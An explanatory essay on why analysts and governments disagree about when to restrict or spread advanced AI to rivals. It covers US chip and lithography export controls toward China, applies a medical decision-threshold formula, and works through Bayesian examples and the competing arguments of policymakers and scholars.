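# Why analysts and governments disagree about when to restrict or spread advanced AI

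## What an AI strategy threshold is

An artificial intelligence (AI) strategy threshold is the level of some observable quantity, or of confidence in some claim, at which a government should start or stop withholding AI from a rival. Governments have begun to withhold AI from one another, but they also have reasons to spread it. The United States limits which AI chips its companies may sell to China, and it presses the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of the machines that make such chips. It also wants American AI to spread through its own economy and most of the world's, and it has allowed some fairly powerful chips to go to Chinese buyers. Because these aims conflict, a government has to decide what evidence would justify changing its strategy.

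In one week in November 2026, the Trump administration blocked Chinese firms from renting computing time on the latest chips in other countries, and a House of Representatives committee then released figures on older chips. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 older Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two firms had asked to sell. (Not all the approved chips were necessarily sold, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.) The day after the figures were released, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). People who follow the subject closely disagree about what standard to use in deciding which restrictions are proper.

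### Two strategies and two views of AI

Denial is the strategy of keeping a rival from getting advanced AI, or the chips and machines needed to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the Biden administration adopted this strategy against China, partly out of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) would dominate irreversibly.

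Diffusion is the strategy of spreading AI widely at home and abroad, including by selling the hardware. The word also means the spread itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, made a diffusion argument in the announcement, stating that selling the chip to China under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

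A government can easily combine the two strategies by selling advanced AI freely to its allies and refusing to sell it to its rival, and most proposals do some of both. The disagreement is about which strategy to use toward the rival.

The disagreement reflects two views of what AI is. On the superweapon view, a lead in advanced AI could give one state decisive power over others. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee the example of a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could win a cyber war with the first strike. On the general-purpose technology view, AI is more like electricity, and it gives power mainly to the countries that use it widely and well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom The Wire China interviewed about his book *Technology and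 the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that the spread of such technologies determines which great powers rise and fall, and that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race.

A sudden "wonder weapon" and a slower shift in the balance of power are not quite opposites. Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, listed both as things that AGI might bring. In *AI and International Security*, four OpenAI staff members (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) treat the two as extremes. In one, AI improves gradually as its makers spend more on it. In the other, its ability jumps abruptly, and a small lead can be decisive. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as hacking, and ordinary elsewhere, between the two.

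Their paper also considers denial from the position of the country that is behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, that country has little reason to attack its rival's AI programme, since an attack would leave it worse off and it could tolerate the result of waiting. If AI quickly brings decisive advantage, it has a much stronger reason to attack. The case for denial therefore depends on the same uncertainty about AI's effects for both countries, although the laggard would use violence where the leader would restrict exports.

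The views differ mainly on two quantities, takeoff speed and military convertibility. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* defines a fast takeoff by its usual mechanism, an AI system that improves itself better and faster than people could, but doubts that this will happen. Military convertibility is how readily a state can turn a lead in AI capability into usable military power. Even the state with the best AI in the world could fail to do this. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would bring wealth or influence only once it performed specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that converting it into either could sometimes prove unworkable.

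It helps to see that these two multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60% but thinks that only one such lead in ten would turn into dominance over other armed states. That person's probability for the superweapon view is about 6%. Someone else might think a fast takeoff unlikely, at 10%, but conversion fairly easy, at 60%, and arrive at the same 6%. They would agree on policy today. They would react quite differently to news that AI had begun to do AI research on its own, because that news bears on takeoff and hardly at all on conversion. (The multiplication is rough, since a spiky AI might yield a decisive weapon without any general takeoff.)

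Such news is an indicator, meaning something observable that bears on which strategy is right. One indicator is how fast AI automates AI research. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and the law student Tal Feldman propose others in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), including shifts in Chinese investment and how fast rivals copy new capabilities. They want intelligence agencies to track these indicators and revise the odds as new evidence comes in.

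A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the policy. Takeoff speed is a crux for a person who supports chip controls only because AI might soon far exceed human ability. It is not a crux for a colleague who would keep the controls anyway to slow Chinese missile design.

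### Chips and the machines that print them

Denial is possible because AI needs a great deal of hardware. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the model for its users. Whoever controls the chips, data centres and electricity largely determines who can work at the frontier. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's capacity in clusters of such chips at about 75% as of May 2025, and China's at 15%.

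The chips in turn depend on lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a coated silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The most capable are immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a far shorter wavelength and print the finest features in a single pass. A factory without EUV can approach this precision by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion DUV machines. All of these machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a government can weaken a factory that already has them by cutting off servicing. A US bill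 of 2026, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict both sales of immersion DUV machines and servicing of those already delivered, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

This chain of suppliers is the main reason to doubt RAND's confident early verdict on restricting AI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacked the chokepoints of nuclear nonproliferation and that "strategies aimed solely at denial will not work." AI does have a chokepoint, because it depends on one Dutch company's lithography machines. But they may still be right that denial alone will not work, since controlling those machines does not stop model files, research ideas and trained people from reaching other countries.

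Thresholds also depend on where in the supply chain a restriction applies. Refusing to sell a rival finished chips affects its AI within months, while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines takes years to have an effect, because the factory would have needed years to start production. A government that wants to restrict the machines therefore has to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

### The decision rule

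Doctors also have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on when a patient may or may not have a disease and the treatment itself does harm. They treat when the disease is likely enough, without waiting for certainty. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants to be nearly 100% sure of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

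The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned that intuition into a formula, which also applies to AI strategy if its terms are redefined. Let p be the probability that the superweapon view is true. Let C1 be the loss from denying AI to a rival in a general-purpose world, including forgone sales, angry allies and foreign customers who switch suppliers. Let C2 be the loss from spreading AI in a superweapon world, where the government has helped a rival towards decisive power.

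| | Superweapon world | General-purpose world |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 0 | C1 |
| Diffuse | C2 | 0 |

Each loss is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available in that world. A zero therefore means only that the government could not have done better, and the right choice may still do harm.

Denying then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C1, and diffusing has an expected loss of p × C2. Denial is the better bet when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

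p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the medical version of the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C2 and H with C1 makes the two expressions identical.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 20% if wrongly diffusing is four times as bad as wrongly denying, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So a person can consistently think the superweapon view is very probably false and still want to withhold the chips. Someone who thinks that denial would wreck alliances and hand the world market to China may demand 80% confidence in the superweapon view before giving up the sales.

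Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula requires the probability and the stakes to be independent. In their example, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the harm that treatment aims to prevent. The same event is therefore counted twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. Analysts would make the same mistake with AI if they defined a superweapon world as one in which China uses AI to dominate the United States, because p would then depend partly on whether US policy worked. It is safer to define it as a world in which a lead in advanced AI would give decisive power to whoever held it.

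C2 should include only the damage that denial would have prevented. Suppose C2 is four times C1 when nothing gets around the controls. If smuggling and rented computing time halve the protection the controls give, C2 falls to twice C1, and the threshold rises from 20% to about 33%. Two people with the same fears can therefore want different policies because only one of them thinks export controls work.

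The formula also uses the same threshold for starting and ending restrictions, and real policy probably needs two. A government cannot recover chips once it has let them be exported, and a rival that has built its own chip industry in response to controls will not dismantle it when the controls end. Both are reasons not to switch policy as soon as the threshold is crossed.

A government can also gather more information before deciding whether to act. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes this option for doctors, who do nothing when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat at once when it is above a higher one, and order a test when it falls in between. For a government, the test is better intelligence about AI, and CNAS recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of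 frontier systems. Testing is useful only if the result comes back in time, so the range between the thresholds narrows the faster someone expects takeoff to be, and it may vanish for someone who expects takeoff within months.

### A worked example

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose one analyst, a sceptic, gives the superweapon view a prior of 2%, and another, a believer, gives it 40%. Both then learn that an AI system has carried out a major research project at a leading lab from start to finish without human help. They agree that such an event is five times as likely in a superweapon world as in a general-purpose one (50% against 10%, for instance).

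Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to apply in odds. The sceptic's 2% is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by five gives odds of 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%. The believer's 40% is odds of 40 to 60, which become 200 to 60, or about 77%.

Now suppose that C2 is four times C1, so that the threshold is 20%. The believer's estimate was already above that before the news and is now even higher. The sceptic's estimate has more than quadrupled but remains below 20%, so the sceptic still favours diffusion. They disagree even though they saw the same fact, interpreted it the same way and weighed the stakes identically.

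A second signal of equal strength, independent of the first, changes that.

| | Prior | After one signal | After two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, each signal 5 times likelier | 40% | 77% | 94% |
| Sceptic, each signal 5 times likelier | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| Sceptic, each signal 1.2 times likelier | 2% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

At 34%, the sceptic's estimate is above the 20% threshold, so the sceptic should now support denial. A sceptic who thought the two mistakes equally bad would have a threshold of 50%. That sceptic would keep selling chips and would support denial only after a third such signal, which would raise the estimate to about 72%.

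With a 50% threshold, shared evidence can also create a policy dispute. Before any news, both analysts are below the threshold and favour diffusion. After one signal, the believer is above it and the sceptic is not, so they now disagree about policy even though both updated correctly.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. It shows a sceptic who thinks each signal is only 1.2 times as likely in a superweapon world, and whose view therefore barely changes. This sceptic would need fourteen independent signals of that strength to reach 20%, compared with two of the stronger kind. The lower figure is reasonable, because someone who holds the general-purpose view also expects AI to become very good at research, just as a believer in electricity expected better motors. An event that both sides expect with nearly equal confidence gives little reason to favour one view over the other.

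The requirement that evidence be independent is also hard to meet. Pruet and colleagues note that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. Three record scores in one month may therefore reflect a single advance, and an analyst who multiplied by five for each would be far too confident.

Governments write export rules in units that a customs officer can check, not in probabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, moved applications to sell the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) gives the cut-offs as a total processing performance (a score for how much calculation a chip can do) below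 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips above either figure still face the presumption of denial.

That threshold is a level on an indicator, and it is precise to the gigabyte, but we can't tell from it which values of p, C1 and C2 would justify it. Kessler's stated reason was that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", which suggests a line that moves up as the best chips improve and so preserves a gap between the two countries. Such a gap makes sense on several views of AI. But an official who came to believe in the superweapon view would have reason to ask how wide the gap must be, and couldn't work that out from the figure of 21,000.

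### Four sources of disagreement

The example leaves four places where two well-informed parties can part ways.

Priors are the most obvious source of disagreement, because people bring different histories to the question. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and concludes that rivals would replicate AGI too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from its vulnerability to a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons. A reader who accepts Fearon's argument will start with a low p, because no lead in AI could then make it safe to invade a nuclear power. A reader who reasons from the pace of recent AI progress may start much higher. Both are using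 evidence, but they disagree about which past cases AI resembles.

The two sides can also disagree about how strong the evidence is. One may think an observation multiplies the odds by 5, and the other by only 1.2. This is harder to spot than a difference in priors, because both sides may agree that AI is advancing very fast. They can discover the disagreement only if each says beforehand how likely a given event would be if the other side were right.

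People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree because they see the stakes differently. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on a crisis exercise that RAND ran six times. All the participants heard that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who saw AGI as giving a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried most about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. This last group complicates the rule a little because its members feared a loss to both countries, which neither C1 nor C2 was designed to cover. The exercises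 show how people reason in a simulated crisis, not what a president would do.

The last source of disagreement is who gets to decide. A formula with one p and one pair of losses assumes a single decision-maker, but there are several. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reporting that, inside the US government, Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports to China, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. The problem is sharper between governments because the losses fall on different countries. If the Netherlands stops selling machines to China, ASML loses the revenue, while much of any security benefit goes to the United States. A Dutch minister could accept every American estimate of p and still arrive at a different threshold. The minister could also accept the threshold but object to Washington applying it to a Dutch company,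 and no indicator of AI progress would settle that objection. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, raised an objection of this second kind in Beijing on 25 November 2026. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own interest in the quarrel, reports that he opposed unilateral measures that reach beyond a country's borders and insisted that the Netherlands make its own export-control decisions.

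## The case for restricting early

Until 2022, the United States aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called this a "sliding scale" and announced that it was no longer enough. He argued that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A month later, the Biden administration restricted China's access to AI chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) contrasts the new approach with the older standard, under which officials stopped a sale if the buyer was likely to use the product for military purposes or if the sale would impair America's ability to stay ahead. Under Sullivan's standard, any sale that narrowed the gap was suspect.

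The administration adopted this very low threshold for denial before ChatGPT existed. The case for it has four premises, though few advocates rely on all of them equally: computing power limits what AI developers can do, a lead in AI is very valuable, selling too much cannot be corrected later, and controls take years to work.

### Computing power as the limit

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers. He set out the first premise in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to American ones. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less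 money, but Amodei argues that this doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because better models are so valuable that developers spend the savings on training them. He therefore saw DeepSeek's efficiency as no reason to relax the controls. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

China cannot make nearly that many chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In its 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, even on generous assumptions. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's, and he expected it to be 17 times as good within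 two years, based on Huawei's own plans.

Chinese developers agree that they are short of chips. They have a reason to complain of a shortage because they want to buy more, but their orders also suggest that it is real. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports demand from Chinese firms for millions of American chips. It also quotes a forecast by Alibaba's top AI scientist, who put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most. The scientist gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason.

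A difficulty for this premise is that the large American advantage in computing power had produced only a small lead in models. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, put the American lead in installed AI computing power at more than ten to one, yet Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, reckoned that Chinese models were only three to six months behind. McGuire replied that the controls constrain China more as models get more expensive. He argued that a state can find enough chips for a $500 million project, which is roughly what he had heard DeepSeek's model really cost, but may not find enough for one many times larger. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might be unable to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, provided the United States did not sell it many chips.

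### How long a lead has to be

A few months might be enough if AI progress feeds on itself. Suppose that two countries each double their AI capability every six months, and that one is three months ahead. It stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other indefinitely. Now suppose instead that each doubling makes the next one twice as fast, so that the doublings take six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on. After a little more than eleven months, the leader has doubled four times and the follower once. The leader is now eight times as capable, although it is still only three months ahead. (These are invented numbers, and no real process could go on speeding up like this for long.)

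Amodei's argument relies partly on this mechanism. If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He added that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Mallaby recalled the unnamed head of a leading AI lab making the case more bluntly. This person told him that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because the race would then be over, so it didn't matter if they leaked or eventually failed.

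McGuire denies that the Biden administration was counting on an intelligence explosion, and his own case doesn't depend on one. He expects AI to handle military logistics, to make better battlefield decisions than commanders and to give whoever has the better model an advantage in cyber conflict. He also points out that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one, works against a lead because followers benefit from the leader's progress.

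Sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip exports to China and other adversaries, also argue for restriction on ordinary military grounds. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, compares chip exports to arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. A cosponsor, Keith Self, says the same chips can be used for military targeting, mass surveillance and cyber operations. None of the sponsors quoted there mentions AI that improves itself.

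The lab head whom Mallaby quoted therefore has an argument that depends on takeoff speed. Amodei's depends on it partly, and McGuire's and Mast's hardly at all. But people who argue from ordinary advantage need a longer lead. Mallaby objected that a few months' head start matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use in its firms and armed forces. McGuire partly agreed, but answered that no skill in applying AI could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. His argument therefore depends on the controls widening the gap to several times Mallaby's estimate.

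Amodei's more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* falls between the two positions. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A three-year lead could be decisive even if AI doesn't improve itself, as long as AI becomes as powerful as he expects within a year or two.

### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

A government that sells too little can sell more next year, but if a lead can become permanent, one that sells too much cannot undo the mistake. Amodei adds that powerful AI could allow autocracies to make their repression permanent. That only one of the two mistakes can be corrected is probably the strongest reason for a low threshold for restriction, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters.

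Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten years of denial would do 100 units of harm if AI is a general-purpose technology, and that ten years of diffusion would do 400 if the superweapon view is true. A government that has to choose permanently would then expect less harm from denial if it thinks the superweapon view is more than 20% likely, the same threshold as before.

But suppose it can choose again after a year, when it will know which view is right. A year of needless denial does only 10 in harm. A year of selling might still do 200, half of the full damage, because the rival keeps the chips and everything it has built with them. The threshold falls to 10/(10 + 200), or just under 5%.

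That result depends heavily on how much lasting harm a year of sales does. If the harm were 10 instead of 200, the threshold would be 50%. Chips do lose value. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024 and has since surpassed it with its newer Blackwell line. Phillips-Robins also notes that officials can revoke an export licence quickly, although this doesn't affect chips that have already arrived. The benefits a buyer gets from using the chips last longer, because more chips make for better AI products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research.

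The low figure also depends on the government lifting the restriction if it proves unnecessary. If the government would never lift it, the loss from needless denial is the full 100, and the threshold rises to 100/(100 + 200), or 33%. Anyone who defends early denial as reversible should therefore be able to say what would lead the government to reverse it.

### Acting before there is proof

McGuire argues against waiting until AI is plainly dangerous to stop chip sales, because an export ban would take a few years to have its effect. In the meantime, the rival could keep using the chips it had already bought.

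His argument is stronger for the machines that make chips. Before ChatGPT made AI a political subject, Donald Trump's first administration pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from shipping its EUV machines to China. In *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and cosponsored the Overwatch Act, claims that this put China at least seven years behind the leading edge. He is an advocate and the figure is his own. Still, if the Americans had waited until 2025 to be sure that AI mattered, Chinese factories might by then have had the machines for years.

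Legislation adds further delay. Mast introduced the Overwatch Act in December 2025, the month Trump decided to let China buy the H200, and it was still not law a year later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had got it into the Senate's annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

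On the safety of AI models at home, Amodei favoured transparency rules first and binding regulation only once the risks were clearer, because rules written too early might impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. He still supported chip controls throughout, and describes them as a way to "preserve optionality". The two positions can be reconciled because regulators need to know which dangers to test for before they can write safety tests, but officials can withhold chips without knowing this, since almost any dangerous use of AI would need chips.

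### Where the advocates draw the line

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan explains how "as large a lead as possible" fits with his other slogan, "small yard, high fence". The first describes how strict controls should be, and the second limits them to a few technologies. The yard contains a small number of high-end technologies with national security uses, which he thinks the United States should refuse to sell to China at all. It can keep selling the rest, including many kinds of chip for gaming and electronics. He puts the H200 firmly inside the yard because it would ease China's biggest problem in frontier AI, the lack of computing power. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts". He doesn't say when a chip should stop being restricted, although the indicators that he and Tal Feldman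 want intelligence agencies to track could in principle help decide that.

Khawam reports that McGuire thinks the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips. In the podcast, McGuire called the largest possible lead the "North Star" of American policy and expected sales to become harder to justify every day as AI improved.

Amodei came closest to giving a number when he wrote that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. Phillips-Robins, who is much less alarmed about the H200, also thinks that quantity is what matters. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year if it could, which would cut the American advantage in computing power from over tenfold to somewhere between 1.2-fold and fivefold. He argues that a couple of hundred thousand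 would probably leave the United States with a large advantage. Officials can measure a limit based on quantity, and the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 are well above his lower figure and well below his higher one.

Unlike most advocates of denial, Amodei also describes how a country could regain access. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and withholds them from everyone else. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. China could therefore qualify by changing how it governs. The plan does not provide for lifting the restrictions if AI proves less powerful than he feared, though that would remove most of the reason for them.

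The Overwatch Act bases its restrictions on how powerful a chip is. In the January 2026 version that Khawam describes, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200. For the H200 and similar chips, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, during which Congress could vote to block the sale. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration submitted a strategy for keeping America's lead, and its technical limits would then stay in place for at least 24 months. By December, the main provision was a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A minimum term like this makes Congress revisit the question at some point, but the date is set regardless of what happens with AI in the meantime.

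None of these advocates names a probability, or a level of AI capability, below which they would go back to selling.

### Leaks and self-reliance

The controls leak. McGuire concedes that smugglers get chips into China, and he pointed out in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on rented American computers. The rule against renting the latest chips abroad came only in November. According to Faisal, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators the next month that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

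Amodei replies that a smuggler can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H200's generation, many of which it could have bought legally before the rules tightened. His argument is persuasive within limits, and it implies that the government's own licences can matter more than smuggling. Khawam calculates that the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule would have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice as many as its own factories were likely to make that year.

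A more serious objection is that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the argument critics made in 2022. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and they could not improve their chips without customers. When Washington stopped Nvidia from selling, it gave them those customers. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case for selling the H200. The Vibes' *Trump sparks backlash over decision to permit advanced U.S. AI chip sales* quotes him as warning that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere within five years, "that means we lost".

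Advocates of denial reply that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. Phillips-Robins notes that China's drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the chip controls, and that Beijing has signalled it will make companies keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to fill the gaps. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that China was importing "to catch up better" and that imports would not weaken its determination to innovate independently. When the United States reopened sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in 2025, Beijing told its companies not to buy it.

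This is good evidence that selling chips would not make China give up. It doesn't show that the controls leave China's pace unchanged, since even a government that was always determined can move faster once its companies have no alternative. To show that, the advocates must also establish that Chinese chipmakers lack machines more than they lack customers. McGuire argues that they cannot expand output quickly because they cannot get enough of the right tools, and that extra revenue doesn't solve this.

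Mallaby offered Huawei's phones as a counterexample. American controls cut the company off from advanced chips and nearly destroyed its phone business, but it recovered by using its own weaker chips and workarounds, such as a phone that takes a mediocre photograph and improves it later on a remote computer. McGuire answered that a phone only has to be good enough. AI chips are much larger, so a factory with older machines spoils far more of them, and a developer needs huge numbers. This is the best reply to Mallaby's objection, but it is convincing only as long as the controls on chipmaking machines hold. It would fail if China learned to make good machines itself or its suppliers went on selling them.

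### A threshold met in advance

McGuire recalled that officials in 2022 disagreed about whether AI would keep improving with more computing power. He thought it was only a strong possibility. They still backed the controls because they judged that the policy's return would be very positive "no matter what". A sceptic could fairly object that this reasoning sets no threshold for acting, since any evidence would justify the controls.

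The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the policy is wrong. If C1, the harm from needless denial, is close to zero, the threshold is too, and a government can reasonably act on very little evidence, just as people insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire. But McGuire's position requires C1 to be small, and evidence about the pace of AI progress cannot establish that.

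Mallaby argued that by treating China as the main danger, the United States may have given up the chance to work with it on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire thinks there was never much of a chance, because Chinese officials see arms control as a trick that helped the Americans win the Cold War. He also pointed out that rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing their best technology, as Washington and Moscow quietly did on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He said he would reconsider if there were a clear reason to think that slowing China down hurts the United States, but he disputes most of the reasons people have offered so far.

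## The case for selling and spreading by default

People who would sell AI to China by default believe that trying to slow China down hurts the United States, or at best achieves little. Some of their arguments depend on what kind of technology AI is. If it is a general-purpose technology, p is probably too low to justify denial at most thresholds. Their other arguments, that denial does a lot of harm and prevents little, would hold even if p were high.

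Arguments about the size of the losses can raise the threshold a great deal. In the earlier example, with C1 at 100 and C2 at 400, the threshold was 20%. If leaks and workarounds cut C2 to 100, the threshold rises to 50%. If denial also makes America lose a valuable hold over Chinese customers, doubling C1 to 200, it reaches 67%. News that AI is advancing faster than expected should raise p, but it needn't change either loss.

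### Being first and using it well

Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory is a main reason to think that p is low. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* sums it up as the claim that being the first country to develop a new technology matters less than people suppose. Ding explains in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) that leadership goes to the country that best spreads inventions from its top firms to the rest of its economy. He draws the theory from three industrial revolutions. The Swiss bank UBS summarises one of his cases, in which Britain's early lead in steam power eventually gave way to American and German dominance.

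*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea of general-purpose technology to armed forces. By its definition, such a technology must keep improving, have many uses in many industries, and bring most of its benefits only after people have redesigned other things to suit it. For example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

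Armed forces took decades to adopt electricity too. The dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884, but electricity did not play a notable part in a major war until 1914, and its military uses kept multiplying until the Second World War. How much a military gained depended on its country's civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on them. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

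On this account, China can still fall behind even if a Chinese lab matches an American model within months, because copying the model doesn't give China the industry that puts it to use. Ding thinks the United States has the advantage in putting AI to use. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he points to the many American institutions that train ordinary AI engineers and to the Chinese companies that still don't use cloud computing. His main advice is to widen the American base of AI engineering skills further, for example through community colleges.

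The theory doesn't imply that America should sell chips to China, and it could even support withholding them. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than reach AGI. Sebastian Mallaby saw examples of this on a trip to China in March 2026, including AI cameras that inspect the underside of bullet trains, a job mechanics used to do. If wide use makes a country powerful, chips that let China run AI in every factory would make it more powerful. Ding's objection to the controls rests on a separate claim, that they help Huawei.

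### Fast models and slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view of AI from the study of how organisations adopt it. Their essay of April 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, and both of these from people's decisions to adopt the products and the spread of their use. Each stage has its own speed limit. The essay therefore expects the large economic and social effects to take decades, and it rejects a fast takeoff. (It offers this as the median outcome and puts no probabilities on it.)

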